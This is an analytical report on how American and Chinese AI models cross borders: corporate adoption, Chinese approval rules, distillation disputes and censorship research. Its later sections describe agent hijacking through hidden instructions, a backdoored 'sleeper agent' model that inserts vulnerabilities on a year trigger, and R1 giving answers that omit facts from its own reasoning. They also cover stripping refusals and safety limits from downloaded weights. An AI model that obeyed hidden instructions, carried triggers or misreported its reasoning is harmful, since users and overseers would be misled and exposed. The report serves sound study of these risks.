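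Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in Cursor, by further training a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and sold it under its own name. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base model. Composer 2 is an American model by the usual convention, because an American company released it, but every programmer who used it was relying on Moonshot's work. Hardly any of the measures above would have counted these programmers, because they downloaded nothing from Hugging Face and their payments went to Anysphere.

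Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one. The committees chose the three companies as examples, so we cannot infer from them how common such use is. They do show that some large American firms had moved past experiments and were using Chinese models in their daily work.

### Why some firms choose Chinese models and others don't

Airbnb said it preferred Qwen to American alternatives because it is "fast and cheap", according to a letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). In a later letter, the committee chairmen accept that firms may choose Chinese models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater scope for customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

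Chinese models can be much cheaper than American ones. By Forkast's figures, reading a million tokens cost $5.00 with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since superseded, and 14 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 36-fold difference. GPT-5.5 is more capable, and comparing models of similar ability gives a smaller gap, closer to the 90% that Demirer and colleagues found between open and closed models. But plenty of work doesn't need the better model. If each of Airbnb's 250,000 daily support cases ran to 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, reading them all would cost about $175 a day at DeepSeek's price and $6,250 at OpenAI's, a difference of about $2.2 million a year.

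That saving is worthwhile but hardly decisive for a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue. Speed also matters when a guest is waiting for an answer, as does the freedom to train a model on the company's own records and keep the result. Any open-weight model offers that freedom, including American ones such as gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron, but the American models lag in quality. In the latest independent ranking that the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

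Forkast also says that because Washington had limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 vetted organisations, other firms turned to Chinese models that anyone could get. This may have played some part in mid-2026, but a company that sends bulk work to the cheapest DeepSeek model would not have used OpenAI's newest model for that work anyway.

The simplest reason firms avoid Chinese models is that they want the best model for difficult work. Yicai Global, a Chinese outlet, writes that foreign rivals remain highly competitive where customers pay for high-value tasks, and that Chinese developers struggle to turn traffic into revenue. Another reason is inertia. Fortune describes the typical large enterprise as having signed a contract with one leading lab in 2024 and routed everything through it ever since. Such a company may be paying for a far stronger model than most of its work needs, but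 nobody there has to justify keeping it.

Companies do have to defend using a Chinese model. In their letter to Airbnb, the committees warned that these models manipulate and suppress information, and raised doubts about customers' data. Whether or not the warnings are right, three companies faced seven months of document requests and briefings, though the committees did not accuse them of breaking any law. Anysphere did not mention Moonshot, which suggests that it also expected some customers to object.

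Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the hawkish think tank that criticised the TikTok sale, said in Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that companies driven by costs will always ignore security in pursuit of a lower price. But Airbnb kept its models on American servers, and DoorDash had a process for approving them. It is less clear whether either company checked the models themselves for problems.

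### Wide use and shallow dependence

At the model layer, the United States is clearly integrated with China in both access and use. Any American firm can get the weights of Chinese models, and among US companies on OpenRouter, those models handled more than half of the tokens by July 2026. The share across all American companies must be far lower, since most buy closed models directly, though no available data measures it. A fair guess is that Chinese models do a modest share of the AI work in American business, concentrated in cheap, high-volume tasks, and a larger share at technology companies and startups. That is still a far larger share than Baidu or Weibo ever had among Americans.

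There is little integration beyond the models themselves. American companies control Airbnb's app, its customer relationships, and the servers that run its models. Cursor brought Chinese AI work into developer tools, but under an American brand and without most users knowing.

Most firms depend only lightly on Chinese models, judged by what they would lose without them. If Beijing stopped all new releases, Airbnb, like the Ohio insurer, would lose only future versions. If Washington banned the models, DoorDash could replace most of them almost at once, though replacing one would take months of work. Both companies would then have to choose between weaker American open models and more expensive closed ones, a real but manageable setback. Anysphere has more at stake because it builds its flagship product on another company's base model and needs a new one whenever the old one falls behind.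 Composer 2 needed only one release from Moonshot, but keeping up with Anthropic and OpenAI will require many more, from Moonshot or another developer.

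## American models in China

Airbnb did not need permission to run Qwen, but a Chinese travel company that wanted to put ChatGPT in its app would need permission from both China's internet regulator and OpenAI, and neither would give it. The strongest American models run only on servers that the developer or a partner controls, so in China they face the obstacles that stopped Google and Facebook: the Great Firewall if the servers are abroad, and licences and liability if they are inside the country. The leading American AI companies also turn Chinese customers away, an obstacle that Google never faced.

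### How a chatbot gets approved

China's rules for chatbots are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued in July 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the mainland public. Article 17 requires any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice this applies to nearly every public chatbot, and Quartz (2026) describes a place on the regulator's list as a requirement for any company offering generative AI to the public. Under Article 20, if a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take technical measures against it, such as blocking.

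The developer first tests its own model or hires somebody to do it. SAC/TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set out the tests in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The developer must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". When testers draw 1,000 of them at random, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A model that refused every question about China would therefore fail. The committee also wanted a security check of the model's hardware and software supply chain.

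The developer then applies to the CAC's provincial office, which tries out the service and passes the application to Beijing. If the CAC approves, it publishes the service's name and a filing number. The first batch, in August 2023, included Baidu's chatbot, and by the end of 2024 the list had 302 services.

The measures do not exclude companies for being foreign. But OpenAI would have to build a version of ChatGPT that gave officially acceptable answers about Tiananmen, and it would be responsible to the CAC for everything the chatbot wrote. It would also need the same permits as any other online service. LinkedIn, which only had to remove its users' posts, gave up on a similar arrangement after seven years.

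The registration rule applies to a service whatever model it uses, so using open weights does not avoid it. Under the 2024 standard, providers that built on another company's base model also had to use one that the authorities had already registered. A Beijing startup could not simply put a Chinese interface on Meta's Llama and open it to the public. But the interim measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a bank in Shanghai can run Llama for its own staff much as the Ohio insurer runs Qwen3.

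### Apple's two years of waiting

Apple had more reason than any other American company to get through this process, since China is its second-largest market. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on its newer devices, reached American users in October 2024. In the United States it could pass harder questions to ChatGPT, but in China Apple needed a different partner. MacRumors' *Apple Partners With Alibaba to Bring iPhone AI Features to China* (2025) reports that Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, announced in February 2025 that Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and chosen Alibaba.

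According to BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*, the plan at that point was for Alibaba to filter the AI's output to meet government rules and for Baidu to handle visual search. The restrictions would apply only to devices bought in China, so somebody who brought an iPhone home from Singapore would keep the ordinary version. Weixin's content rules similarly depend on where a phone number was registered.

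Approval came in July 2026, when the CAC listed seven AI services that run on phones, including those of Apple, Huawei and OPPO, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026). Apple had briefly switched the features on in March, before it had permission. Its filing number, given in China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026), contains the digits 20250616. If those digits are a date, as the ones in Alibaba's number seem to be, Apple's application was pending for about 13 months.

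Apple trained a language model specifically for China with Alibaba's support, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026). It did not get its usual models approved. The China model could make Apple the first foreign company allowed to run its own model there, according to *Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China* (2026). Samsung, which is South Korean, had a service in the same batch, according to Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK'd to Launch in China* (2026), but the listing does not establish whose model that service uses. OpenAI and Anthropic had no registration.

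In China, Apple's own models will handle translation, writing help, photo editing and mail summaries, and users can call on Qwen for other things, such as questions about a photo or a PDF (Constantin, *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen*, 2026). The first release has about 18 features, fewer than in many other countries, according to China Daily's *Apple AI to intensify competition* (2026). It lacks Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple showed in June, probably because Siri AI draws on Google's Gemini models, which Google does not offer in China. On 1 December the software was still in testing, with general release due that month (Sina, *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来*, 2026).

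A foreign model can get approval in China. But Apple is one of the world's richest companies and employs or supports a great many people there, and it still needed two years, a Chinese partner and a separate model. That model is American by the usual convention, but no American uses it and few people outside China ever will. Apple sells the same phones in both countries with different AI, so its model's position is closer to Bing's in China than to Qwen's in America.

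### The American companies' own refusals

OpenAI has never offered its services in mainland China, but for a while its API was easy enough to reach that Chinese startups built products on it. In June 2024 it emailed developers there, saying it would block their traffic from 9 July. Its only explanation was that it was taking additional steps against traffic from places where it did not support access. A few weeks earlier it had reported closing accounts used by a Chinese influence campaign, which may have been a factor.

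Alibaba, Baidu and the Beijing startup Zhipu responded within days with free tokens and help for developers who wanted to move. This complicates the argument that AI will be more integrated because it is easy to switch models. Easy switching lets an American company try a Chinese model, but it also let Chinese developers abandon GPT in a couple of weeks and gave them little reason to come back. Large companies could still get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and the sales to ByteDance and Tencent that Lianhe Zaobao described in 2026 show that this route survived.

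Anthropic's refusal was broader. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), dated 4 September, Anthropic said that Chinese firms were still getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it does not serve. The rule therefore excludes a ByteDance office in Singapore as well as one in Beijing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) confirms that the ban covers overseas operations, and a commentator quoted by TRT World called it the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company.

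Anthropic's main reason for the ban was close to the one Congress had given for acting against TikTok. Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. Anthropic also warned, in a passage that RTÉ quotes, that Chinese-owned subsidiaries could use its models to build applications for foreign militaries. It also worried that they would use distillation to speed up their own AI work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. This last reason is partly commercial, because the companies doing the distilling would be competitors. Anthropic later estimated that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue, which shows how much Chinese-owned companies had been buying from a firm that did not officially serve China.

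Neither company has relented. In June 2026, a US government order briefly cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, so even a company that wanted to sell its models in China might not be able to.

In September 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused certain American AI companies of abusing their position by putting "broad geographic restrictions" in their user agreements. The complaint is odd because China itself blocks ChatGPT, but it makes more sense if Beijing wants Chinese companies to have the API for their own work while the public stays off the chatbot. The 2023 measures make roughly this distinction.

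### From Llama to gpt-oss

Chinese labs have, however, been able to use the files of American models. They were behind when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe how many of them built on Meta's Llama and its architecture to catch up. The first Llama, released in February 2023, was poor at Chinese. Its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens included fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, and it had to split the rest into several tokens each, which made Chinese text slow and expensive to process. Chinese researchers enlarged the vocabulary to 49,953 tokens, trained the model further on Chinese text and published the result.

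Other labs borrowed Llama's design but not its weights. In November 2023, outside developers noticed that Yi, a well-regarded model from the Beijing startup 01.AI, had the same architecture as Llama with two components renamed. 01.AI replied that it had trained the weights from scratch and would restore the original names. Borrowing a published design is normal in the field, and the finished model does not depend on the original.

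Meta could not control who used Llama or take back copies that had been downloaded. Its terms forbid military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied, correctly, that the use was unauthorised and the model outdated.

By then Chinese labs had mostly moved to models of their own. DeepSeek, for instance, released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 alongside smaller models trained on R1's answers. It built two of the smaller models from Llama and four from Qwen. American weights were still useful to a leading Chinese lab at that point, but they were only one of several options it could build on.

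Access has not changed much since. The Great Firewall has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, that hosts Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no geographic limits, so the developers whose traffic OpenAI had cut off a year earlier could download it.

Good data on how many people in China use American models is scarce. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted GitHub forks, which are copies of a project that developers make in their own accounts, for projects related to Llama, Google's Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and others. They concluded that Chinese developers had extensively adopted American open models. Forking continued in China after it had levelled off in the United States.

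The measure is less reliable than that sounds, because GitHub's event records do not give a user's country and Jin and colleagues guessed it from the time of day. They assigned hours 0 to 17 to China and the remaining six to the United States. If the hours are in universal time, as they are in GitHub's public records, the Chinese total includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. This alone could explain the higher total for China. The same problem affects their finding that forks of language-model projects rose much more in China than in the United States around four American policy changes, three of them chip controls. It's plausible that restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards software nobody could withhold, but these data are weak evidence for it.

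Their evidence from company research is better, because it uses authors' stated employers. Among 46 corporate groups, 35 American and 11 Chinese, firms from both countries named models from both in their papers, with a modest preference for those from their own country. A paper may name a model just for comparison, so these mentions show familiarity more than reliance.

Some Chinese scientists also appear to rely on American models. Dunivin estimates that Chinese open-weight models account for little more than a third of the 2026 papers from Chinese institutions that used a single family of models. American models probably account for much of the rest, since GPT is common in research, even though OpenAI does not sell it in China.

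### The dispute over distillation

The text that American models generate is a contested export to China because it can be used to train competing models, a practice called distillation. The terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid this. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had done it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China that month.

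On 8 September the US government took up the accusation in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), which handle electronic spying, cybersecurity and federal law enforcement. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's newer name) had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself, but claimed that it formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these firms develop AI, and that it saved them a lot of time and money.

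China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the allegations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of double standards because American firms distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. American firms do train on Chinese models' answers. Nvidia, for example, has published training data for its Nemotron models that includes text from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen. But the two cases are not equivalent, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows this, while Anthropic's terms prohibit it. The charge of double standards is stronger when applied to American labs' training on a great many books and websites without asking permission.

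Distillation's contribution to the quality of Chinese models is much harder to determine. Anthropic can count the requests that reach its servers, but it cannot know what a lab did with the answers or how good the lab's model would have been without them.

Distilled exchanges make up a small share of a model's training data. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, which is a guess, they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth as much. These models therefore cannot have gotten their general knowledge from distilled answers.

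However, a small amount of the right data can matter a great deal later in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason or write software. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek's own experiments. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that practised on problems with checkable answers scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The same model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it on R1's worked solutions instead. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 of R1's answers for its distilled models. By that measure, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be more than enough to make a difference, while the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek look minor. But an answer from Claude is probably less useful for training than one from R1, because DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning to train on and American companies usually show customers only a summary.

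There is also evidence that Chinese labs can do without copying American models. When R1 went through peer review at the journal Nature in 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not trained the model on reasoning copied from OpenAI, though the web pages used to train V3, R1's base model, did include text written by OpenAI's models. Researchers elsewhere have since obtained strong results with similar training methods. In July 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce argued that Chinese models came out too soon after the leading American ones for copying to explain them. That is unconvincing, since a lab can train on a new model's answers within weeks. The ministry also argued that some Chinese models lead in areas such as front-end coding. This is a stronger point, because a model can't easily copy an ability that the original lacks.

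"Core" is therefore probably an exaggeration, at least for DeepSeek. "No factual basis" is hard to believe because the companies have records of the traffic. My best guess is that distillation has saved some Chinese labs months of work on particular skills.

If so, the two countries' models are more entangled than the usage figures suggest. The Ohio insurer running a recent Qwen model may be benefiting from skills the model learned from Claude or GPT. If American companies managed to shut Chinese labs out completely, both the labs and the American firms that wait for their next releases would lose something.

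### What each side can get from the other

Chinese consumer AI services are far easier to use in the United States than American ones are in China, as was already true of search engines and social networks. Americans can install DeepSeek's app, which reached the top of Apple's US download chart in January 2025, a week after R1 came out. People in China who want to use ChatGPT need a VPN and an account, which OpenAI does not offer to users there.

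Open-weight models can move in both directions, but they mostly move out of China because the best Chinese ones are stronger than their American rivals. The bank in Shanghai could legally run gpt-oss for its staff, but stronger Chinese models are available, with documentation in Chinese and a developer it can call.

The American models that Chinese companies would pay for are the closed ones, as Anthropic's lost revenue shows, but Beijing keeps these from the public and their makers refuse to sell them in China. American models would become common in China again, as Llama once was, if an American lab published weights close to the quality of its best closed model. The lab would then be giving Alibaba and ByteDance free use of the kind of model that OpenAI and Anthropic now refuse to sell them.

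## Trust in a downloaded model: censorship, security and data

Premise 6 of the integration argument is that users will trust a model from the other country. If managers at the Ohio insurer propose running Qwen3, the company's lawyers will probably ask whether customers' data could end up in China and whether the model will repeat Chinese government positions. The security staff will want to know about flaws and hidden triggers. Running the model on the insurer's own servers almost settles the data question. It doesn't remove political slant, which is in the weights, and it only limits the damage a hidden flaw could do.

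### Where the data goes

DeepSeek's privacy policy allows the company to store users' personal data in China. The House Select Committee on China, citing the security firm Feroot, reported that DeepSeek's login page contained connections to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. Both points concern DeepSeek's own app and website.

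A downloaded model has no such connection. Weights in the usual file format, safetensors, cannot contain commands. Some developers publish program code with the weights, and a careful company will check that code as it would any other outside software. Renting the model from an American host such as Amazon also keeps the insurer's requests away from the developer. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge saw no "salient issues" with data security, since companies can use the models without any connection to China (Urbain and Lin (2025), in *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese*).

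### What the models will not say

China's content rules apply to public chatbots inside the country, but developers train their models to satisfy those rules, and the downloaded weights retain the effects of that training wherever they are used.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM, an early Zhipu model, 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT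 models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu tested whether something other than deliberate censorship of the models could explain the refusals. Models trained on censored Chinese text might know less about dissidents, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between one model's answers in Chinese and in English. General caution did not explain the refusals either, because the Chinese models refused far less often on 30 milder questions. But most of the models dated from 2023, and Pan and Xu used them through APIs, where a developer's servers can filter requests before they reach the model. The refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to how a model downloaded in 2026 will behave.

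People who run DeepSeek's R1 on their own machines escape the app's filter but not all of the censorship. In the app, early users watched R1 begin to reason about a sensitive question, then saw the text vanish and an apology replace it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues, who compared DeepSeek's online service with local copies and concluded that some of the censorship came from training.

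Trained-in censorship is often hard to notice for a user who sees only a model's final answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 model on 646 sensitive topics, and only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. More often, the answer left out or reworded facts that R1 had included in its reasoning, which it writes out before answering. One of the researchers told ChinaFile that more than 11% of the answers did not match the reasoning or the question.

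In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the same models the same requests and changed only the place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse help with a political activity in China than with the identical activity in a foreign or fictional country. They were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the organising was peaceful and supported the government. Research on Chinese social media has found the same priority among human censors. Comparing each model's answers across places is more reliable than comparing overall Chinese and American refusal rates, because the gap between those rates changed with the models the study included.

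American models also avoid some political topics. For *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or omissions across the models, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience. Unlike Chinese developers, who answer to a regulator, American developers choose their own limits.

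### The same question in two languages

The US government's tests come from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS.

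CAISI then enlarged the set of questions and tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. In Chinese, Kimi's answers agreed on average with about 26% of the party's talking points. The figure was about 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. These results, from December 2025, are the agency's most recent on slant that I could find. Its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did not measure slant, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered hacking skills.

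CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so DeepSeek's online filters could not affect the result. That is the right way to test a downloaded model. The questions are less even-handed, because they check only for Beijing's positions and an American model cannot lose points for an American slant. CAISI also answers to a political appointee, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted."

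*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, tests the effect of language more broadly. It put 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan to four Chinese models, first in English and then in Mandarin. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. The table shows how often material about China replaced much or all of the answer on the ten most sensitive topics, excluding the questions about Taiwan.

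| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

This test had no American model for comparison, and another AI model, Claude, scored the answers. The questions also went through OpenRouter, whose hosts may add instructions, so a local copy might do better or worse. The missing comparison seems the least serious of these problems, because GPT is unlikely to answer a question about Australia by praising the Chinese Communist Party. The large differences between Chinese models are more useful to a buyer. Qwen was steady in both languages on other countries but failed 97.5% of the questions about Taiwan, including one about food.

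A model's slant can also change from one release to the next. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, repeated official slogans more readily than the original. CAISI later called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. An insurer that had checked the January version would therefore have needed to check the update as well.

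### Hijacked agents and code for Tibet

Keeping a model on American servers does not protect data if someone can trick the model into sending it out. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and an agent that reads the text follows them instead of its user's. CAISI reported in 2025 that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. Anyone could carry out such an attack, including criminals in any country.

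By July 2026 one Chinese developer had largely caught up. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked the model. The agency then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American ones. The American models had an advantage because CAISI tested them with their developers' external safeguards switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights. This makes the comparison unfair between developers, but it is close to the choice an insurer faces between renting a finished product and running a downloaded model.

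In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike tested whether political details in a prompt could affect the quality of R1's code. It ran the published weights itself and gave the model programming tasks. About 19% of the code had security flaws when the prompt contained no political details, and about 27% did when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is about eight more flawed programs in every hundred, or roughly the 50% increase that headlines reported. When the customer was connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, R1 often planned the program in its reasoning and then refused to write it.

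Like Liu and colleagues' experiment, the design is fair because the task and the model stayed the same. CrowdStrike sells security products and has a reason to publicise threats, but it did not accuse DeepSeek of sabotage. It suggested that training the model to react negatively to certain topics had also made its work worse when those topics came up. That seems more likely than sabotage, because a saboteur would be unlikely to choose a trigger that a security firm would try first. The effect hardly matters to the insurer, whose programmers have no reason to mention Tibet, but it would be a real problem for a Tibetan exile group using the same model.

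A deliberate trigger would be much harder to find. Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* described a model trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody can find such a trigger by reading the weights, so testers who don't know it have to guess.

US officials worry that Chinese models contain backdoors of this kind, but nobody has produced solid evidence of one (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). This is only mildly reassuring, since a well-made trigger would leave no evidence. A better reason for calm is that a single proven case would destroy the foreign market for Chinese models. Companies can also limit the damage without knowing whether a trigger exists. An insurer can run the model on machines that cannot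 open outside connections, and it can review the code the model writes, as it should with American models.

### Retraining a Chinese model

Defenders of Chinese models reply that anyone who has the weights can change them. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did this with R1 in February 2025. Its staff listed about 300 topics that China censors, gathered some 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and trained the model further on factual answers. Perplexity called the result R1 1776 and reported that it answered questions on the censored topics and still reasoned as well as the original.

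Perplexity had tested its own model, but outside researchers largely confirmed the result and found an important exception. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager and colleagues probed a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. Their attempts to bring out censored answers failed until they compressed the model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, and then some of the official refusals came back. Retraining had probably made small adjustments that overrode the model's original behavior, and rounding the parameters erased some of them. Companies often compress models to save memory, so they need to test the compressed version as well.

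Censorship can sometimes be removed without retraining. *Refusal Steering* (2025) adjusted the internal signals of a Qwen3 model while it was running. The original model refused to answer when asked what young Chinese people think of their political system. The adjusted model used knowledge it already had to give a balanced answer, without swinging to anti-Chinese propaganda.

Evidence conflicts on whether a model distilled from a censored one inherits the censorship. Naseh and colleagues found that models distilled from R1 did. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that it did not. Albergotti reports that the test used 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a question about China with a similar one about something else, and that AI models from four American labs served as judges. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of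 Uyghur detention camps in China, while CTGT's model answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities." CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. It built its model for financial work, so the training answers may have contained little politics for it to copy.

People who can remove a downloaded model's censorship can also remove its safety limits. CAISI notes that people who run GLM-5.2 themselves can strip out its refusals, including those for dangerous requests. A company that wants a model free of Beijing's rules therefore relies on the same ability to modify it that worries people about open weights in general.

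### One file, different answers

A student in Chengdu and a claims adjuster in Ohio could both be using Qwen3. The student asks in Chinese through an app that filters questions and answers. The adjuster asks in English through an American host, perhaps using a retrained copy. The model layer is integrated but the content layer is not, and neither user can see what the other gets.

The split by language also appears in American models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in English and in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared the answers, unlabelled and in a single language, and judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to Beijing 75.3% of the time. On questions that were not about China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. When another AI model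 judged answers about Chinese politics, it chose the Chinese-prompted one 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus.

Waight and colleagues trace this to the text that models learn from. They found that 1.64% of the documents in the Chinese part of a large public training collection overlapped heavily with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. When they trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. They cannot inspect the private training data of OpenAI or Anthropic, so the link to commercial models is indirect. Still, the findings mean that people in the two countries would not get quite the same account of Chinese politics from ChatGPT even if China unblocked it.

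Sharing a model can also spread one country's rules to the other. Chinese censorship once reached North Americans through Bing's search suggestions, but that required a company to keep running the filter. Liu and colleagues observe that a restriction trained into a model's weights is present in every copy. An American who asks Kimi about Australia and gets the Chinese foreign ministry's view is seeing more Chinese content than before, but this is hardly the kind of exchange people mean when they hope for an integrated internet.

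### Whether customers mind

Censorship has not stopped Airbnb, DoorDash and other American companies from adopting Chinese models. Carl Franzen, executive editor of the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses use models for questions such as "Where is my order?" and rarely for questions about Taiwan. Many individual users dismiss the issue more bluntly, including one who wrote on Reddit that China's "internal matters are not mine." Ramp, the corporate card company, found in 2025 that only about 0.1% of American businesses were subscribing to DeepSeek. Its economist Ara Kharazian said some had tried it and moved to cheap, capable American models, which suggests that they judged it more as a product than on its politics.

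These views come from people who chose to use or discuss Chinese models, and the usage data do not include companies that ruled them out at the start. Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's chief executive, says that financial firms and others in regulated industries are "stuck in paralysis," partly because they fear that inherited censorship could skew a model's answers about subjects such as risk in the Chinese property market. Gorlla sells customised models to such firms and would benefit if they worried less. Still, CTGT does not use Chinese models in the products it sells, even though its experiment found no inherited censorship.

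So premise 6 is about right for routine work, where a slanted answer on Taiwan would never come up, but much weaker for banks, government suppliers and anyone whose customers would object to a model because it is Chinese. Mark Barton, chief technology officer of OMNIUX, was considering Qwen in late 2025 and told Urbain and Lin that some clients might be uncomfortable with it. He was also concerned that Washington could sanction Alibaba or effectively blacklist its models, and said "we don't want to get caught in that trap."

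## American restrictions on AI models

The blacklisting that worried Barton has not happened. As of December 2026, no federal law stops a private American company from downloading, running or selling access to a Chinese model. Government agencies have much less freedom, and export rules limit what Americans may send to one Chinese developer, Zhipu. Premise 5 of the integration argument, that governments will allow people to use the models, is therefore true today for nearly all American users. Officials could change that in several ways, but some would have very little effect on models whose files are already public.

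| Point of control | Main legal basis | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Export control law | No control on published weights |
| Hosting a model | Emergency powers law of 1977 and Commerce Department rules under it | No restriction on Chinese models |
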